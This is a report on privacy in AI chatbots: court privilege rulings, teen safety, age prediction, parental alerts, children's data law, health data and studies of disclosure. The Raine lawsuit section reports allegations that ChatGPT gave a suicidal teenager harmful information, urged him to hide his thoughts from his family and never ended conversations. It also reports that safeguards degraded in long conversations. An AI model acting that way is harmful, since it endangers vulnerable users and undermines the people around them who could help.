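In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman charged with fraud had used Claude to work on his defence and sent the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same Manhattan court, ruled that prosecutors could use the documents because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. Rakoff also held that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect conversations and disclose them to third parties, including the authorities.

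In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan magistrate judge refused to make a woman hand over material about her use of ChatGPT in her employment case. Because she was representing herself, the judge could treat it as work product, a category that protects material a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. A party normally loses that protection by disclosing the material to an opponent, but the judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not count as disclosing the material to a person. This ruling is easier to reconcile with the one in Heppner's case because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had hired lawyers.

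Neither ruling protects people who ask a chatbot about their health or their marriage. Rakoff's reasoning works against them because it treats a company's terms as evidence that its users have no confidentiality. Each right a company reserves to read and share chats, even for safety, could make those chats easier for a court to obtain.

Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order. He thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The best argument for this comes from *Jaffee v. Redmond*, the 1996 US Supreme Court case that recognised a privilege for psychotherapy. The court reasoned that patients will not speak openly if they fear disclosure, and that treatment then fails. Many people now tell chatbots the kinds of things patients tell therapists, including some who cannot afford a therapist.

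But a therapist has professional duties to the patient, and chatbot companies have not accepted equivalent ones. It would be odd for a court to treat a conversation as too confidential for a judge to see while the company trains on it and pays contractors to read it. If the company could invoke a privilege, it could also hide evidence of its product's failures. OpenAI has an obvious interest in such a rule because dozens of lawsuits depend on what ChatGPT told people.

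The privilege would therefore have to belong to the user, who could waive it to sue the company. It would also need exceptions. Attorney-client privilege survives the client's death, and if an AI privilege did the same, the Tumbler Ridge shooter's estate might be able to keep her chats from the families of the people she killed. An exception for serious violence could prevent that. R.K.C. might get no protection, because people who sue over their mental health often lose the privilege for what they told their therapists.

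A more modest rule would have better protected the people whose conversations are in the 20 million logs. It could require a court to consider whether a neutral expert can extract the evidence before giving a litigant the private conversations of people outside the case. The newspapers could still test OpenAI's defence, and no legislature would have to decide whether a chatbot is more like a therapist or a search engine.

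## Teenagers' accounts: age prediction, parental alerts and children's data

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company's systems detected the danger he was in but the company did not act on it. OpenAI has since begun estimating every user's age and alerting some parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. These measures may save lives, but they require the company to analyse more of what its users do and to tell some parents things their children have not told them.

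### What OpenAI's systems recorded about Adam Raine

He started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was telling it about his anxiety by late autumn. According to the *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the parents' law firm, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for categories such as self-harm, and flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm. The software's confidence was above 50% for 181 of them and above 90% for 23. It flagged two or three messages a week in December and more than 20 a week by April.

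ChatGPT's memory feature had also saved his age. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day with the chatbot. His parents allege that OpenAI never ended a conversation with him, and that ChatGPT gave him harmful information and urged him to hide his thoughts from his family.

The last photograph he uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk. Software that scores each image separately can miss a danger that the account's earlier flags would make obvious. A crude rule, such as alerting a reviewer after ten self-harm flags in a week, would have identified his account by April. The rule requires only a running count of flags, but the reviewer would need some recent messages to judge what was happening.

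The family's lawyers could have produced these scores after his death by running the chats through OpenAI's moderation software, which outside developers can use. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI could have known in April 2025, which is a weaker accusation than ignoring scores it already had.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. He also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

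The repeated advice to seek help counts in OpenAI's favour, but it also suggests that ChatGPT detected signs of a possible crisis more than 100 times. If the earlier suggestions had not helped, there was little reason to expect that another would. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Edelson PC cites OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o, the model the teenager used. It handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly in 100% of single-message tests but only 73.5% of tests with longer conversations.

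The parents and OpenAI, which they blame, both use the stored chats as evidence, including the teenager's account of his own mental health. The parents found the chats by searching their son's devices, and without the chats they might never have learned what ChatGPT had told him. OpenAI argued in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

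Under its *Order Re* (2026), the Superior Court of California is handling *Raine* together with other suits over ChatGPT, despite the Raines' opposition. Two of the eight cases in the original motion to coordinate concerned minors, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) noted. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to double to at least 50, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By 1 December Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service, which would shield the company from the stricter rules of product liability.

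### Whether scanning creates a duty to act

The parents argue that OpenAI chose to scan its users' messages, that the scans showed a child was in danger, and that OpenAI could have intervened. ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text, so they say the company could have made it stop the conversation too.

The second step is the least certain. A score that no employee sees is weaker evidence of knowledge than the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, which OpenAI's staff had read. But if unread scores never counted as evidence, a company could escape responsibility by deciding not to look at them.

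The strength of the third step depends on what the company is supposed to do. Changing the chatbot's answer or ending the conversation reveals nothing to anyone. Once software has scored a message, using the score to withhold dangerous information doesn't reduce the user's privacy any further, so the case for a duty to do so is very strong. Alerting a parent or calling an ambulance discloses a secret, and a mistake could hurt the child, so a duty to do either needs better evidence than a single score.

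The family wants OpenAI to end a conversation automatically when a user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Their lawyers also criticise a 2024 instruction that told ChatGPT to give people in distress space to feel heard and not to quit the conversation. That instruction had some merit, since a teenager who has finally confided in someone may take an abrupt ending as a rejection. ChatGPT could refuse to give dangerous information and keep talking while it tried to connect the teenager with a person, but in a conversation of several hundred messages it would have to refuse every time.

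When a company's legal duty depends on what it knows, that can discourage it from looking, as with reports to the police. Product liability partly avoids this problem. If a chatbot's design is defective because it encourages a suicidal child, the company cannot excuse the design by saying it never scanned the child's messages. But in another ChatGPT death case, a federal judge, Seeborg, wrote that claims of failure to warn users depend on the specific risks the defendant knew about, according to the Daily Journal. If OpenAI persuades the California court that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, claims based on knowledge could become more important, and companies would have more reason to avoid learning about risks.

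It would be better to impose the duty on any company that offers minors a chatbot that invites them to confide in it. Scanning would then be one way to meet the duty, and a company could not avoid the duty by scanning less.

### How OpenAI estimates a user's age

OpenAI announced age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. Previously, users received teenage protections if they gave an age under 18 at sign-up. The new model estimates whether an account belongs to a minor, regardless of the age its owner gave.

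According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the age-prediction model uses how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in November, also lists the general topics a person talks about. The estimate can change, so an adult's account may be restricted after months of use.

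If the model predicts that a user is under 18, or OpenAI is not confident either way, the account gets the teenage version. This version reduces graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI shows no advertisements in these accounts. The user can keep asking questions without proving their age.

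Adults can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and stops running age prediction on the account. The check is not available to every account. Biometric Update criticised OpenAI for calling it fast and simple without plainly labelling it as biometric.

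OpenAI calls age prediction "not perfect" but gives no error rate. If 100,000 of a million users were under 18, and the model recognised 90% of them but mistook 5% of adults for minors, it would restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults. One restricted account in three would belong to an adult, and 10,000 minors would still have the adult version. Such errors are far more tolerable here than in a search for violent users, because minors are much more common than people planning an attack and the police do not visit adults who are wrongly restricted.

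The 10,000 missed minors are the more serious problem, and they may not be a random tenth of minors. A lonely 16-year-old who discusses philosophy at three in the morning could seem more adult than a classmate who asks about homework after school. OpenAI should publish separate error rates for minors and adults, since a single accuracy figure could hide how many minors are missed.

### Why protecting minors means analysing adults

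OpenAI uses age prediction to find out which accounts belong to teenagers, so it has to analyse adults' accounts too, including those of adults who gave a correct date of birth. The woman who asked about her sleeping tablets wanted medical information, but her topic and the late hour may now also help a model estimate her age.

An adult who dislikes this continuing analysis can instead show Persona a face or a passport. Many people would prefer a single check, but it can be a worse option for someone who has no valid ID or is hiding from a violent partner. Identity checks also create records that thieves want. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside support company might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos, some of them submitted in age appeals. Persona's seven-day retention limit reduces but does not eliminate this risk.

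Under purpose limitation, protecting children is a legitimate purpose, but OpenAI still has to show that each signal is necessary. If account age and hours of use predict age almost as well without topics, OpenAI should leave the topics out. OpenAI wrote in January that it would learn from the rollout which signals improve accuracy, so by now it should be able to say how much the topics help.

OpenAI could analyse conversations less if it gave everyone the teenage version until they verified their age, but this would push far more adults into identity checks. Phones could supply an age group instead. California's AB 1043, passed in 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account and to give apps an age bracket. A parent who sets up a child's phone could then protect the child without any company studying the child's conversations.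 Teenagers could still give a false age on a phone they set up themselves, so the method works best for younger children.

### What parents can see and when OpenAI alerts them

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager unlinks the accounts. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and can turn off memory or the use of chats for training. They cannot read the teenager's conversations through these controls.

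Alerts are the exception to this confidentiality. If automated systems detect that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. These reviewers may see the teenager's messages before a parent knows that anything is wrong. If they find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification, unless the parent has turned alerts off. OpenAI has said it will share only the information the parent needs in order to help.

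The human check is worthwhile because an automatic alert about a school essay on *Romeo and Juliet* could lead to a frightening conversation at home, and parents who received several false alarms might ignore a real one. But reviewing alerts takes time, and OpenAI's pages on age prediction do not report how many alerts are sent, how quickly they arrive or how often they are mistaken.

The alerts also reach only parents who have linked an account. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, three months after age prediction began. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. He told The San Francisco Focal that the family had felt their son was "totally safe". Parents who see no danger have little reason to link an account, so the alerts will miss many of the families least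 aware of the risk.

### When the parent is the danger

If a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT that her father hits her and that she wants to die, and her account is linked to his, the parental alert could go to him. He would not see her words, but he would know that she had told ChatGPT something, and he could take her phone and read the conversation.

A boy who has not told his parents that he is gay faces a similar problem. Even an alert that mentions only distress will lead most parents to ask what is wrong, and he may have to choose between lying and coming out before he is ready. Coming out could lead to an awkward conversation in some families and cost him his home in others. He could also foresee this and stop confiding in ChatGPT, and then neither his parents nor OpenAI would know that he was in danger.

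A school counsellor who hears that a parent is violent would normally contact child protection services instead of that parent. OpenAI's reviewers could follow a similar rule when a teenager's message is flagged, but they may have to read well beyond that message to learn that her father is violent. Reading less would protect her privacy from OpenAI, but the reviewers could then put her in danger by alerting her father.

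OpenAI could ask teenagers to name a second trusted adult when they link their accounts, and let reviewers choose whom to contact. An abusive parent might supervise that choice, so reviewers would also need the option of contacting a crisis service. For most suicidal teenagers a parent is still the right person to tell, and the Raines plainly wish someone had told them. The cases where a parent is the wrong person are a stronger reason to change who receives some alerts than to drop alerts altogether.

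Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in 2026 and found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that, of those users, 22% had talked about feelings or challenges in their lives and 20% had asked for advice on their mental health. Scaled to Australia's 2.5 million children of that age, the group who asked for mental health advice comes to about 400,000.

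### The lawsuits over children's data

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI. They mainly accuse it of making false claims about safety. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These last two claims are in tension, because a company that checks ages more carefully has to collect more data about everyone. A court could still accept both by requiring OpenAI to check ages with little data and delete it soon afterwards.

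The day before, a Hawaii mother had filed a proposed class action against OpenAI for her two children, aged 12 and 16 (Maxwell, 2026, *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children’s Data*). She alleges that the company trained its models on children's chats without valid consent, Law360 reports. According to the complaint, a child could open an account by giving a name and claiming to be at least 13 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data*). She argues that ChatGPT's terms of use are void for minors under California law. If she is right, OpenAI could not treat a child's acceptance of those terms as permission to keep and reuse the chats.

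The younger child started using ChatGPT in February 2026, after OpenAI had begun to roll out age prediction. The model may have judged the account correctly, since OpenAI describes a system that sorts people into under 18 and over 18. But the main American children's privacy law protects those under 13, so an account correctly placed in the teenage version could still belong to a child whose parents should have given consent.

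### How long companies may keep children's data

The main rules differ in the ages they cover and in how much they limit storage.

| Rule | Who it protects | Limit on keeping data | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended COPPA rule (US) | Children under 13 | Only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose of collection; never indefinitely | Companies had to comply fully by 22 April 2026 |
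| SB 243 (California) | Users of companion chatbots, with extra duties towards known minors | None | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Children's Code (UK) | Under-18s | The minimum needed for the parts of a service the child is using | In force since 2020, with a year to adapt |
| Age-Restricted Material Codes (Australia) | Under-18s | Mainly about access to harmful content | Most took effect on 9 March 2026 |

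The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to services aimed at children under 13 and to companies that actually know a user is that young. The amended COPPA rule requires a written retention policy that states why the company collects children's data, what business need it has for keeping the data and when it will delete it. A company also needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to others, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rule, does not consider disclosure for training AI integral.

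COPPA's knowledge test creates an incentive much like the one in *Raine*, since a company may avoid the law's duties by not learning a child's age. To reduce the legal risk of checking ages, the commission announced in February 2026 that it would not take action under the rule against certain services that collect data solely to determine age, if they use it for nothing else and delete it promptly.

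The same law gives parents a right to review the data a company has collected from their child. That makes sense for a six-year-old's game account, but it would also give a violent parent the right to see what a 12-year-old had told a chatbot. OpenAI's accounts for teenagers are more confidential, because parents cannot read the conversations through the parental controls.

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which respond in a humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors that they are talking to software and should take a break. From July 2027 they must report each year how many crisis referrals they have made, without any personal details about users. The law effectively requires operators to detect suicidal messages but sets no deadline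 for deleting them.

Britain's Children's Code sets no fixed retention period either, but it explains how the ICO expects services to apply data protection law to users under 18. A service can either establish users' ages with enough certainty for the risks involved or give all users the protections meant for children. If parents can monitor a child's activity, the service should make it obvious to the child when they are being monitored. This would help a teenager decide what to write, but not one who has nobody else to tell.

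Neither of OpenAI's pages on age prediction gives a shorter retention period for teenagers' chats than for adults'. ChatGPT ordinarily keeps a saved chat until the user deletes it, so a 13-year-old's confessions could still be stored when she applies for her first job. Automatically deleting teenagers' chats after a few months would be a simple protection. It would need an exception for cases under investigation, and parents whose child had died might find less evidence of what the chatbot had said.

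Australia's findings show what can happen when companies monitor too little. eSafety examined four companion apps, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, for July to September 2025. None had robust age checks. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users who wrote about self-harm to sources of help, and Chub AI did not look for such messages. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety.

Apps that monitored less did not always give users more privacy. Nomi, for example, kept details of the image prompts it detected involving abuse, self-harm or pornography so that it could later test its models for weaknesses. The regulator asked how often the apps' detection tools were wrong. Chub AI had no figures, Nomi no longer recorded them, and Chai gave only ratings of high, medium or low. Companies that do not measure their errors cannot tell how many children they miss or how many innocent users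 they flag. Character.AI measured its classifiers' performance but did not give the regulator an error rate. It has since ended chat for Australian users under 18, and Chub AI has withdrawn from the country.

### Child abuse material that scanning has found

American companies must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they find it, but federal law does not require them to search for it. OpenAI searches for it anyway, even for business customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, about 80 times the 947 it sent in the first half of 2024, according to WIRED's *OpenAI’s Child Exploitation Reports Increased Sharply This Year* (2025).

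OpenAI told WIRED that it had expanded its capacity to review and report material at the end of 2024, and ChatGPT also had many more users, so the increase does not show that abuse became 80 times as common. One image can appear in several reports, so the number of reports is not a count of offenders or rescued children. Still, some of these reports could lead police to a child who is being abused now, and they are by far the largest body of evidence in favour of scanning chats.

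Scanning for child sexual abuse material is more reliable for known images than for new images or written descriptions. For known images, software compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with fingerprints of material that investigators have already confirmed. This is accurate, takes moments and doesn't require keeping innocent users' chats. New images and written descriptions need a classifier, which makes more mistakes. In 2022 The New York Times described a father whom Google reported after he photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

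Of the apps in the Australian study, Character.AI reported to NCMEC known child sexual abuse material in users' prompts, but not new material. Neither Chai nor Nomi told eSafety that it reported such material to NCMEC or to any law enforcement body. Users who upload or request this material have an extremely weak case for privacy, and a company that detects it and tells nobody may leave a child with an abuser.

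### Leaks of children's conversations

In January 2026 two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, looked into Bondu, which makes talking stuffed toys for young children. They found that anyone with a Gmail account could log in to the company's web portal and read children's conversations. The portal exposed more than 50,000 transcripts, according to WIRED's *An AI Toy Exposed 50,000 Logs of Its Chats With Kids to Anyone With a Gmail Account* (2026). It also showed children's names, birth dates and likes, and the names of relatives.

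Bondu took the portal offline within minutes of hearing from the researchers and brought it back the next day with proper login checks. It said it had found no sign that anyone else had gained access. So the leak may have harmed nobody, but a stranger could have used a child's name, favourite snack and pet's name to win the child's trust.

Bondu had built the portal so that parents could check their children's conversations and staff could monitor how the toy was working. Parents' access was meant to keep children safe, but the portal exposed their conversations. An alert about a worrying exchange could have given parents most of the benefit without a searchable record of everything their child had ever said to the toy.

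OpenAI's 75,027 reports are a reason to scan messages and images as they arrive, and to preserve the few that the company reports. Bondu's 50,000 transcripts were mostly ordinary conversations that the company had no need to keep for long. A company could therefore scan for abuse material, delete other chats quickly, and still get most of the benefit of scanning.

Some dangers show only over time, such as an adult slowly winning a child's trust or a teenager whose messages grow darker each week. To detect these, a company could keep a count of flags and a few weeks of a minor's recent messages. Flags on Adam Raine's messages rose roughly tenfold between December and April. A few months of weekly totals would have shown the trend, and if those totals had leaked, they would not have revealed the text of his messages.

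## Patients' disclosures outside medical confidentiality

Adults also tell chatbots about their illnesses and suicidal thoughts. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT a health question every week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Doctors have a legal duty to keep such questions confidential, but ChatGPT users rely mainly on OpenAI's own promises. The company changed an important one in November.

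### ChatGPT Health and its changing terms

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space where users could connect Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal and Weight Watchers. Americans could also import lab results, visit summaries and clinical history from their doctors. The woman who took a second dose of her sleeping tablets would have had a good reason to import her records, because ChatGPT could have checked the strength of the tablets and whether her other medicines made the second dose more dangerous.

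OpenAI stored Health conversations, files and memories apart from other chats, with additional encryption. ChatGPT could use ordinary chats to answer a question in Health, but it could not carry information from Health into ordinary chats. OpenAI also promised not to train its models on Health conversations. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that the separation had to be "airtight", especially as OpenAI was considering advertising.

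OpenAI gave up most of that separation on 23 July, when it began offering the feature to all American adults. Early users had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the space set aside for them, so OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any chat. This can help a user with an allergy find a suitable restaurant, but it also means that a diagnosis can appear in a chat about dinner, which she might overlook when deleting her medical chats.

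At first, ChatGPT asked before using connected records, unless the user had told it to stop asking. Since September, new connections have defaulted to a looser setting, "Allow low-risk actions", according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. Users can switch to "Always ask".

Before the November change, OpenAI had promised not to train on conversations that used connected records, whatever the user's training setting. Under its *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November, it still does not train on the records themselves, but it may train on conversations that refer to them if the user's settings allow it. If a man with training turned on asks ChatGPT to explain a positive HIV test in his connected records, OpenAI may train on the conversation but not on the lab report. Someone who connected her records in August had no reason to turn training off for these chats, because OpenAI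 had told her the setting did not affect them.

OpenAI still reserves the right to use Health data to prevent fraud and misuse, and to share it with outside companies that help with "safety monitoring". The notice does not exempt this data from human review. An abuse reviewer could therefore read a flagged conversation about medication, and since November a contractor on a programme like Project Lily might read one that nobody had flagged. The additional encryption helps protect the data from thieves, but OpenAI can still decrypt it.

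If a user disconnects her medical records, OpenAI deletes its synced copy within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has already repeated from the records stays in her chats until she deletes them.

### Why HIPAA covers a hospital's chatbot but not a patient's

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the clearing houses that process their transactions. It also binds their "business associates", companies that handle patients' information on their behalf. Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the information and for whom, not on how sensitive it is. When a patient links her records to ChatGPT, OpenAI is working for her, not for her hospital. HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy, but not the one OpenAI receives.

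OpenAI tells users in *What is ChatGPT Health?* that HIPAA does not apply to the consumer product. It does not offer a business associate agreement for that product, but hospitals can get one with a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare. Such an agreement sets out what the supplier may do with patients' information. The supplier generally may not use the information in ways the hospital could not, and it must report breaches. When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the information if feasible.

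HIPAA sets no maximum retention period, so during the contract the supplier may keep conversations for as long as the agreement allows, which could be no time at all or many years. If a hospital adds a conversation to the patient's medical record, state law may require it to keep that record for years. The woman with the sleeping tablets could therefore leave a longer-lasting record with her hospital's chatbot than with her own ChatGPT account, yet have more privacy, because the law would restrict who could use the record and for what.

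Where HIPAA does not apply, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their users. In 2023 the online counselling company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the commission accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers despite promising to keep it private. This kind of enforcement gives users little help if a company made few promises about privacy.

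### State laws on health data and therapy chatbots

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, fills part of the gap. Companies must get a person's consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell any health data. People can demand that companies delete their data and can sue over violations. Nevada has a similar law, but it does not let individuals sue. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that both laws may cover some of what users provide.

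The Washington law has an exception for detecting fraud and other illegal activity, and a company that relies on it has to show that it applies. The exception fits a search for criminals better than a search for suicidal users, who are not breaking the law. To search for suicidal users, a company would probably need consent, or would have to argue that it cannot provide a chatbot safely without searching.

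Other states regulate chatbots that offer therapy. A 2025 Utah law prohibits suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information or their messages, with limited exceptions. Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy the same year. General-purpose chatbots may fall outside these laws if their makers do not present them as therapists, and OpenAI states that Health is not for diagnosis or treatment. A man in Utah could therefore have more protection telling a therapy app about his depression than telling ChatGPT.

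New York's law on AI companions, like California's, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts. A company that runs a companion chatbot nationally may have to scan for suicidal messages to comply with one state's law and justify the same scanning under another state's privacy law.

### How a therapist's confidentiality compares

The rules for American therapists vary by state, but the main differences from ChatGPT are clear.

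| | Therapist | ChatGPT with connected health records |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Professional and legal duty of confidentiality | OpenAI's terms, which it can change, plus consumer and state privacy law |
| Records | Usually notes; separate psychotherapy notes get extra protection under HIPAA | Both sides of the conversation, word for word, until the user deletes it |
| Exceptions | Mainly serious danger, child abuse and legal demands | Legal duties, safety, fraud, a sale of the business, and breaches of terms that OpenAI identifies in its "sole discretion" |
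| Remedies | Complaint to a licensing board or federal regulator; a lawsuit under state law | Complaint to a consumer regulator; a lawsuit in some cases, including under Washington's law |

A patient's therapist also benefits from a privilege in court that chatbots lack.

Though similar, the exceptions differ in when someone else learns what the patient said. A therapist can question a patient before deciding whether anyone else needs to know, but a stranger at OpenAI may read a conversation before anyone has established that there is a danger. So even a patient who turns out to be safe may lose some privacy with the chatbot that she would have kept with the therapist.

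A duty of confidentiality alone does not keep records safe. In 2020 a hacker blackmailed patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, with notes stolen from their treatment. Stolen chat histories would give a blackmailer the patients' exact words.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, about what OpenAI reported that month.

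| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including less explicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the numbers cannot be added together. The numbers are also based on what people write, not on diagnoses, so they might include a novelist drafting a suicide note and would omit someone with severe psychosis who asks only for recipes.

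OpenAI worked with clinicians on detailed guides to the signs of each problem and used them to measure real conversations. It called the results an initial analysis that might "change materially", and gave no error rates. It also acknowledged that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

When something is this rare, a tiny error rate can distort the total. Suppose that 0.10% of users were planning suicide, and that the software caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.08% of users correctly and 0.07% incorrectly. The total would match OpenAI's 0.15%, but nearly half of the flagged users would not be planning suicide, and the software would have missed a fifth of those who were.

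OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were acceptable, but they were not judging whether users were in danger. OpenAI has not updated the estimates in its later announcements about mental health. In May 2026 it described serious situations only as "rare".

To find these users, OpenAI had to run software over the conversations of the more than 99% of users who showed no such signs. A random sample would have been enough for the estimates alone, but a company that wants to help each person in danger has to check everyone's conversations.

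The burden then falls mostly on people who are ill. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analysed chats that users of companion chatbots had donated for research. Among conversations in which people revealed a lot about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. A classifier that detected suicidal thoughts perfectly would flag almost one in five of these conversations, but hardly any about routine tasks such as editing spreadsheets.

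Human reviewers could not read everything such a system flagged. If they spent ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI would need about 5,000 full-time staff. It must therefore let software decide most cases or set a higher threshold for human review. Either choice protects privacy, but reviewers will not see some of the chats of people in real danger.

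### Do people say less when someone may respond?

The best evidence on whether anonymity affects disclosure comes from research that did not involve chatbots. In early 2009, researchers gave mental health questionnaires to 611 British military personnel in Iraq, alternating between an anonymous version and one that asked for the person's name, date of birth, service number and addresses (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012, *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*). In the anonymous group, 4.8% reported symptoms suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 1.7% of those who gave their names.

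The researchers had promised both groups that commanders would not see their answers and that nobody would be referred for care. Even so, asking for names apparently made some people hold back. But this result is based on 15 people in one group and 5 in the other, so the true difference could be slight or very large. For common mental disorders such as depression and anxiety, the difference between the groups (22.9% and 18.1%) was not statistically significant.

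More recently, in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Knorr and Ammerman (2025) studied people who knew that someone would respond to their answers. The American participants had all had suicidal thoughts in the previous six months, and rated their thoughts on a phone three times a day for 30 days. If someone reported active suicidal thoughts of at least 3 on a scale of 5, a researcher tried to call within 12 hours. When participants were later asked whether they had answered honestly, 48 (59%) of the 81 who remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey admitted hiding or understating them at least once.

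Among those who had considered doing so, between 70% and 80% did not want the researchers to contact them. About half feared a welfare check by the emergency services, and about a third feared being taken to hospital against their will, even though the researchers had explained that survey answers alone would not lead to a welfare check. In 78 calls, the researchers never had to send the police or have anyone admitted.

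Knorr and Ammerman had no comparison group without monitoring, so they cannot show how many participants would have hidden their thoughts anyway. Of the 43 participants who suggested improvements, 3 said that knowing a researcher would check in made them more comfortable about being honest. But 23 said they would be fully comfortable only without some of the safety measures, such as the calls or the possibility of a welfare check.

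The calls seem to have helped a little. When participants had reported worse thoughts than usual, their next score averaged 4.95 after a call and 5.22 without one, on a scale from 4 to 20. Knorr and Ammerman doubt this difference matters clinically, though they suggest calls might help people at higher risk more.

In *Non-disclosing youth*, a survey of young people about telling mental health professionals of suicidal thoughts, 25.9% gave concern about confidentiality as a reason for staying silent. Young people with this concern may turn to a chatbot because they think nobody will find out.

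In a chatbot experiment, *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had people talk either to a "stranger" that promised to forget them or to a "companion" that promised to remember. Participants who discussed loneliness in the first session felt more comfortable with the stranger. If they began with hobbies, the difference disappeared and they enjoyed the companion more. The experiment measured comfort, not how much people revealed, and neither chatbot mentioned monitoring. The researchers logged all messages from both groups for technical reasons, without reading them, so the people who felt safer with the stranger were mistaken about what it kept.

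Together these studies make it likely that some people would tell a chatbot less if they knew that staff might read their words or send help, but they do not show how many. Suppose that 1,000 people would tell ChatGPT about a suicide plan if they thought nobody else would know, and that its replies alone would lead 50 of them to get help. Suppose also that monitoring doubles the chance of help for anyone who still confides. If 800 people still confide, 80 get help, but if only 400 do, 40 get help, which is fewer than without monitoring. The other 600 would also lose whatever comfort or advice the chatbot would have given them.

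The 59% in Knorr and Ammerman's study is inconclusive, because someone who hid a bad day once may have reported the next one. Today the effect on ChatGPT users may be small, since many do not know about the monitoring. A company that explains more clearly who may read a conversation treats users more fairly, but it may find fewer people in danger. Relying on users' ignorance is a poor solution, because a single news report about a police visit could inform them.

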